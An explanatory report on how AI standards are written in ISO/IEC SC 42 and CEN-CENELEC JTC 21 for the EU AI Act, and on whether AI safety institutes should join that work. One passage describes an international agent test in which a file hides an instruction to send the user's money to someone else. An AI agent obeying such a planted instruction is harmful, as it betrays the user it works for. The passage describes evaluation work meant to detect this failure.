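The most specific example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard that China says it led and says is used in Europe. It gives organisations a process for ensuring the quality of the data they use to train and evaluate machine-learning models. Korea's ETRI led ISO/IEC 5259-1, which is part of the same series. An American convened WG 2, the working group responsible for the series, in the year it was finished. China, Korea and the United States can each truthfully say that they led part of this work.

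If Europeans use the standard, that would show they found it acceptable, but not that China wrote its important passages. "Use" could mean that European companies follow it voluntarily, or that CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard. Adoption under the Vienna Agreement does not depend on which country supplied the project leader.

A list of the 78 standards would make the Chinese claim much easier to assess, especially if it included each document's number, its current stage and the Chinese expert's role. ETRI's announcement includes the equivalent details for part 2.

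## Who drafts the European standards in JTC 21, and do government institutes take part?

National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft European AI standards in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's AI Office has the best-documented role of any public body. Its staff attend meetings and review drafts, but they don't vote or write text. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has helped with the reviews. National laboratories and safety institutes could take part through their countries' delegations, but JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' employers, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they do.

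### Why these standards matter more in law

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show separately that it complies with the EU AI Act. Harmonised standards remove much of that work. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, the authorities would then have to prove that the system did not comply.

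The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. It amended the request in 2025 (as M/613) to match the final law. The request covers ten subjects:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
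- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment.

All ten concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice instead. Safety institutes mainly test general-purpose models, so much of their expertise falls outside what the Commission asked JTC 21 to write.

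The Commission also decides which finished standards get legal effect. It checks each one against the Act and the request, and can refuse to reference it. The European Parliament and member states can object after a reference appears, and the Commission can then withdraw it. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so.

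### Who can take part?

More than 20 of the 34 member countries had representatives in JTC 21's drafting work in September 2025, according to slides by the committee's Danish secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Experts apply to join through a national body.

Seven European Commission officials were registered as "European Counsellors", five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems in drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission stressed that the officials have no vote and take no part in drafting. They can still have a lot of influence, because the experts want the Commission to reference their standard and the officials can tell them what it lacks.

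In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission can hire outside assessors for such reviews but decided to rely on its own staff for AI. The staff used the assessors' checklist, under which tests should be reproducible, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. The last criterion is hard to apply to a quality management standard, which has to cover competence and resources, so the Commission presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

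Organisations can also follow the work as partners or liaisons. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counted 17 that could comment on the draft quality management standard. EU law gives a recognised role to four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. One of these, Small Business Standards, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU helps fund the four bodies' work, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC across all subjects.

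#### Why Britain has a seat and the United States does not

The UK is one of seven countries outside the EU whose national bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC, so BSI can appoint experts to JTC 21 and respond to its drafts. BSI must also adopt the finished European standards unchanged, as it did with *BS EN 18286:2026*. The presumption of conformity applies only under EU law, so in Britain it mainly helps companies that sell to the EU.

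ANSI is not a member, so NIST and CAISI have no American delegation to join. A US company may be able to place an employee on a European country's committee, depending on the rules there, but a US government agency has no obvious way to do the same. NIST could send comments to a European national body during a public enquiry, and that body would decide what to do with them. SC 42 remains the easier way for NIST to influence a European text.

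#### How many experts work for companies?

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on who drafts the standards in JTC 21. The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

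This figure is hard to interpret. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered, and the full results are on a platform that the public cannot use. "Independents" could include consultants with AI companies as clients. The figure also doesn't show how many experts came from public authorities or from institutes that test AI. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay somebody to attend every meeting while a university researcher may have to fit the work around teaching.

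### The complaint about transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

The group relied partly on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards the complainants had requested.

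The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the rulings did not make drafts or minutes public. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the committees. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is a reasonable objection to the ban, but the Commission could still name the companies, since publishing a list of employers would not stop anybody from taking part. On naming them, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the impact on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

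In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the standards properly, but she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency. If CEN and CENELEC respond by publishing experts' affiliations, outsiders will be able to see which institutes have experts in JTC 21.

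### Which government institutes have a documented role?

**The EU AI Office** has a documented role in monitoring and review. Its regulation unit attends regularly, and staff from its safety unit took part in the February 2025 review. The safety unit is the nearest EU equivalent of a safety institute, so its participation is good evidence that people doing similar work commented on European drafts. The Commission has not published their comments, so outsiders cannot check whether the drafts changed as a result.

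The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, used to monitor JTC 21 under the separate status of "European Institutional Stakeholder". Its staff joined the 2025 review, and some have access to the committee's documents. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, several of whom work at the JRC, also wrote a report on harmonised standards for the AI Act. JRC researchers could therefore influence a draft through the Commission's reviews or their published work, though neither counts as drafting it.

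LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, evaluates AI systems, so it would be a natural member of the French delegation. Other national laboratories could join their own countries' delegations. The Commission named no national laboratory in its reply, but it was not asked to. LNE's expertise is not evidence that it contributed to any particular draft.

The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Physical Laboratory could both take part through BSI, but BSI's membership is not evidence that either did.

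The Commission says it has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to join JTC 21's work. In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told a Council working party that authorities could get early insights by sitting on their national committees. This suggests that some authorities were not on those committees, though it could also have been routine promotion.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) states that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. A similar statement about a government institute would help settle whether that institute took part. The statement about ANEC's experts doesn't identify which wording they got into the standard.

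### When does JTC 21 adopt an ISO/IEC text?

JTC 21 prefers to use international standards where they fit the AI Act, and writes its own where none meets the legal requirements. When JTC 21 and SC 42 develop a text in parallel, SC 42 usually leads the drafting.

Most of the drafts meant to support the Act were JTC 21's own in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union body that leads the task group on inclusiveness:

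| Subject | Draft | Lead | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | JTC 21 | Public enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specification | JTC 21 | Commission preview before enquiry |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | Working group resolving disputed comments |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | JTC 21 | Drafting under a new scope |
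| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | JTC 21 | Drafting under a new scope |
| Datasets and bias | Two separate drafts | JTC 21 | Working drafts expected in December |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | SC 42 | Enquiry vote about to open |
| Evaluation of language processing | ISO/IEC 23282 | SC 42 | Committee draft |
| Robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | SC 42 | Enquiry vote expected that month |

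#### Two management standards

JTC 21 took up ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption in Europe, but the Commission ruled that the standard could not support the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. National bodies received the international text for a European enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and SIST, the Slovenian standards body, issued its edition of the European version in May 2026. Companies can use the standard in Europe, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirement.

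JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), uses "quality" to mean meeting regulatory requirements and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty".

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company selling software that ranks job applicants could treat damage to its own reputation as a risk to manage, alongside harm to applicants. Under EN 18286, the relevant risks are harms to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. These would include unfairly rejecting applicants, even if the company lost no business as a result.

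JTC 21 still used a good deal of ISO and IEC material. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 takes five definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, including those of "training" and "machine learning model", and many more from ISO's template for management standards. An annex compares the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. But the draft takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act.

None of the source notes for the definitions cites NIST or a safety institute. The definition of risk resembles NIST's, but the draft cites JTC 21's own risk management standard as the source, and the AI Act defines risk in almost the same words.

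#### What this means for work that enters through SC 42

When JTC 21 adopts an SC 42 standard unchanged, it also adopts any wording that came from a government institute. One example is the list of roles in ISO/IEC 42001, which probably came from NIST's AI RMF. The list has little legal effect in Europe because it is in a note and the Commission did not accept the standard for the AI Act's quality management requirement.

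An institute's work is more likely to gain legal weight through the projects that SC 42 and JTC 21 run in parallel. NIST says it contributes to one of these, ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language processing. SC 42 leads that project, so NIST can argue for a better metric there without a seat in JTC 21. If the published standard included that metric and the Commission later referenced the standard, American measurement work would help companies show compliance with EU law. However, there is no known public record of what NIST has contributed, and the Commission might not reference the standard.

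When JTC 21 writes its own text, an institute can no longer count on its SC 42 work being carried over. JTC 21 was drafting a standard on datasets even though SC 42 already had a series on data quality, including ISO/IEC 5259-4, which China says it led. It was also writing its own cybersecurity specification, although NIST contributes to ISO/IEC 27090 on the same subject and ETSI was about to adopt EN 304 223, based on a British code. JTC 21's experts could still choose to borrow from any of these.

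### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. By September 2025 the secretariat expected to deliver the first ones in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies risked having to comply before they had harmonised standards to follow.

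The secretariat blamed the technical complexity of the work, the time needed for consensus and the many experts new to drafting standards. Wider participation, one of the committee's aims, therefore contributed to the problem.

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards intervened that autumn. On 30 September they postponed new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two more measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*:

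- They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- They allowed a standard to skip its final vote if countries approved it at the enquiry stage.

After the enquiry, the committee normally revises the draft, and the national bodies vote again. Under the faster procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version.

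Some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected, according to ETUC, whose newsletter does not give their reasons. The measures reduced what most participants could do. Working groups would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments" after the small group had finished with them. A laboratory that joined late could not expect a place in the small group. If the final vote was skipped, even a good comment it made at the enquiry stage would not change the first edition.

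CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. JTC 21's chair also took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for applying the measures. CEN-CENELEC's reply addresses access to the drafts, but commenting on them is less useful if the comments have to wait for a second edition.

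#### The AI Act's new dates

The EU then gave companies more time through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. One of its recitals mentions the delay in preparing standards.

The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety laws will apply from August 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI was not postponed and took effect in August 2026.

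#### What had been published by late 2026

EN 18286 was the first standard published to support the Act. It seems to have needed neither of the October shortcuts. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, before the small drafting group existed, and the standard's catalogue entry shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. National comments from the enquiry could therefore still have changed the first edition.

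CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to reference it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard took almost three and a half years to go from the original request to legal effect. Under the Act's old timetable, companies would have had to comply with the Act for ten weeks before they could rely on the standard.

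EN 18286 covers only quality management, one of the ten subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first standards in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

Where no harmonised standard exists, the enquiry draft lets a provider use other standards or technical solutions to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A provider could therefore use a test method published by NIST or a safety institute without waiting for JTC 21 to adopt it. But the provider would have to show that the method was good enough, because using it would not give a presumption of conformity.

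## Should safety institutes do more in standards bodies?

Safety institutes should probably do more in standards bodies, but mainly on testing. SC 42 is already drafting documents on red teaming and generative AI, and the institutes' experience of testing advanced models would help. But they have few staff, and some of their methods are too new to standardise. So far they have mostly published shared guidance through their own international network. Such guidance is quicker to produce than a standard but carries less weight. There is no known public record that the network has submitted any of its work to SC 42.

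### The case for a larger role

In 2024 Fort gave three reasons for safety institutes to take part in international standards work. The institutes have both technical experts and the credibility of a government body. They already work with one another across borders. They can also bring together companies, researchers and others in their own countries, which helps them represent the public interest.

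The third reason matters because most experts in AI standards bodies work for companies. National bodies know a lot about standards but less about AI, so Fort worried that industry could capture them. An institute could give them technical advice without having a product to sell.

However, institutes aren't entirely independent of industry, because they rely on companies to voluntarily give them early access to models. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that this close relationship could weaken oversight.

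### Fort's three models

Fort described three groups of countries in which institutes could work on standards and rated each on three criteria. Responsiveness is how quickly the group can write and revise standards as AI changes. Legitimacy is how widely countries and other interested parties would trust the result. Expertise is whether the group has the technical knowledge to write usable standards.

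| Model | Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | Institutes from the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement on AI safety from May 2024 | High | Low | High | Testing and management standards, such as safety thresholds for advanced models |
| US and China | The US institute and a Chinese counterpart, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management standards, such as plans for responding to incidents |
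| Globally inclusive | SC 42, with institutes advising their national bodies | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and standards that let systems work together |

Countries could use all three at once. For example, the Seoul signatories might write a testing standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42. But most of their institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and other countries might resist standards written by a group of mostly rich countries.

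The US-China model would need the most diplomacy. China had no official safety institute in 2024, so another Chinese organisation would have had to take part. The two countries also test for different things. Araujo and colleagues describe Chinese technical guidance on testing generative AI that covers both widely recognised risks, such as disclosing trade secrets, and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Fort suggested starting with incident response, which is sensible because the two sides could agree on a procedure without agreeing on what a model should refuse to write.

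Fort gave reasons for the ratings but did not measure anything, and the "low" rating for SC 42's expertise looks too harsh. Fort based that rating on the national bodies, which are general standards organisations, but the people who debate the wording in working groups include specialists from AI companies and research institutes. SC 42 may still lack people who have tested the most advanced models, and that is probably the best reason for safety institutes to join.

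### The route outside standards bodies

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It does not mention standards bodies.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

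#### Joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint testing exercises. One tested models in languages including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. It covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI).

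The third exercise tested AI agents, and all ten members except the United States took part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

Singapore's half used 158 tasks, in English and eight other languages. In some of them, an agent had to read a file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to send the user's money to somebody else. The agent failed if it obeyed the instruction, even partly. Two other models judged what the agents did, and human annotators then assessed the same behaviour, which showed how often the models disagreed with people. A committee writing rules for automatic scoring would need this kind of evidence.

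The members cared more about the method than the scores because testing agents was so new. They had to adapt some tasks from chatbot tests, and they used simulated tools to avoid causing real harm.

The members did not have equal control over the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. France and Korea ran their own variations in the third exercise, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. This supports Fort's low rating for the legitimacy of a small group. In SC 42, by contrast, each participating country has one vote, regardless of its computing power.

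#### Shared guidance

In February 2026 the network announced eight areas of agreement on evaluation, such as defining a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and considering different languages. It also listed five open questions, including how to test a whole AI system and how much to reveal about tests for dangerous capabilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

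The network's first full guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for organisations that test other people's models with existing benchmarks and automatic scoring. Much of its advice is practical. For example, an evaluator with 1,000 questions who follows the suggested proportions might use 5 to see how the model responds, about 745 to refine the prompts, and the other 250 only for the final score. The last group is kept separate because refining prompts on those questions could make the model look better than it is.

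NAAIMES left out red teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether AI makes a person better at a task, and guidance on interpreting results. Much of the institutes' most distinctive work is therefore missing, including most of what they learned from the third joint exercise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to cover agents in later guidance.

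#### Has the network sent any of this to SC 42?

There is no known public record of the guidance being submitted to a standards body. In July, UK AISI mentioned continued coordination with standards bodies but did not name a committee or project. The simplest way to submit the guidance would be for a national body such as BSI to propose it.

The guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmark tests, and NAAIMES credits the draft throughout. The evidence that CAISI influenced the network is therefore much better than any public evidence that it influenced SC 42. None of the 27 works in the guidance's bibliography is an ISO or IEC standard.

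If Singapore's project in SC 42, ISO/IEC 42119-8, later resembles NAAIMES's guidance, that would be weak evidence that the network influenced the standard. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say the standard builds on the Starter Kit, which NAAIMES also cites, so the resemblance could come from that shared source.

#### Was the smaller group quicker?

The network is the closest example so far of Fort's first model. Its members include Kenya and nine of the eleven Seoul signatories; the other two, Germany and Italy, have no seats of their own. Fort rated this model's responsiveness "high", and the network issued its first guidance 20 months after its launch.

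The network worked much faster than SC 42 did on ISO/IEC 42001. But ETSI took slightly less time than the network to turn a draft British code into a European standard, so a standards body can also work as quickly as a small group of institutes.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which was also running joint tests. The guidance took about seven months, counting from the network's December 2025 meeting, where members discussed best practice. "High" seems fair for that stage, although the subject was narrow and the members did not have to agree on binding requirements. They have not tried to set the safety thresholds that Fort gave as an example, and they have not yet had to revise the guidance.

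#### What guidance can and cannot do

The network's guidance is free, and countries can use it immediately. Australia's Department of Industry published it as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* on 24 July 2026. But auditors cannot certify anyone against it, and following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Countries outside the network also had no vote on the text.

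*Beyond the Binary* (2026) considers what standards should apply before a developer releases a model for anyone to download. It describes ISO certification as ideal but too slow, and favours having safety institutes lead work on risk thresholds and test methods.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses other researchers' more ambitious proposal for a new international AI organisation, which would develop standards and certify countries that complied with them. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These standards would have far more force than the network's guidance, but governments would first have to agree to create the organisation.

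### Objections to a larger role

#### Industry should lead

If institutes wrote standards themselves, as in Fort's first model, they would depart from the American approach, in which government is one participant among many. Araujo and colleagues add that the institutes could duplicate the work of standards bodies.

The objection is much weaker if an institute only sends an expert to a working group. The expert would have to persuade the other members, most of whom would probably still come from industry. CAISI's instructions are to help industry develop voluntary standards, which it could do inside a committee.

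#### The science is immature

NIST warned in its 2024 plan against writing standards ahead of the science, and in 2026 it wrote that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can significantly change a model's results. They also cite the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

These are good reasons not to standardise such methods yet, but also for institutes to take part, because SC 42 is drafting its documents on red teaming and generative AI anyway. If the institutes stay away, the committee could adopt weak methods without hearing from people who know those methods' limits. Some practices also seem ready to standardise, such as reporting how uncertain a result is.

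#### A standard can outlast the models it was written for

Developers will have released many new models by the time SC 42 finishes its red-teaming document, due in December 2027. ISO standards also typically come up for revision only every five years, as Fort points out, although a committee can start earlier. If a standard required a particular benchmark, the best models might soon all score close to the maximum, making the results useless for comparing them.

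SC 42 could avoid much of this problem by putting only lasting rules in the standard. Evaluators will probably always need to keep their final test questions separate from the ones they use to refine prompts. The choice of benchmark changes much faster, so the institutes could cover it in guidance they update themselves.

#### Institutes need their staff for evaluations

If one of the six technical evaluators at Korea's institute spent half their time on a working group, the institute would lose about 8% of its evaluation capacity, possibly for two or three years.

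Some institutes can afford standards work more easily than others. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues reported funding of about £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, but $10 million for 2024 and 2025 for the American one. Even so, Britain had left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub.

Institutes could divide the standards projects among themselves, much as Araujo and colleagues suggest they specialise in different parts of AI safety. They could also comment on drafts without attending every meeting. Because they have so few people, it makes sense for them to concentrate on projects close to their own tests, such as ISO/IEC 42119-7 on red teaming and 42119-8 on generative AI.

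#### Governments could use institutes to steer the text

Safety institutes answer to governments, which could use them to push for wording that favours domestic companies. Some recent statements give other countries reason to worry about this.

In 2024 the United States emphasized wide participation. In its plan that July, NIST stressed neutrality and the inclusion of poorer countries. In the network's mission statement, the United States and the other members promised to engage countries "at all levels of development".

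By 2026 the United States described its aims in more national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) repeats the AI Action Plan's language about American values and authoritarian influence. It also commits CAISI to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, alongside high-quality measurement science.

China also presents national leadership as an achievement when it claims to have led 78 AI standards, but the count doesn't show what the government wants from them. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues reported that China wanted international cooperation on AI to happen mainly through the UN. This approach would include many more countries than the network does and would give China a seat.

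Britain combines national and shared aims. When the network changed its name, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain would "lead from the front" and unlock AI's benefits for everyone. In its digital standards strategy, the government also presents EN 304 223 as evidence of British leadership.

Governments would still have a say in SC 42 if safety institutes were kept out, because government agencies already hold some countries' votes. No single government can force a text through, because other countries have to vote for it. Fort notes that experts in working groups should disregard national interests, but this is hard to enforce. Institutes could make their proposals easier to trust by publishing the supporting test data where safe, so other delegations can check whether a method works.
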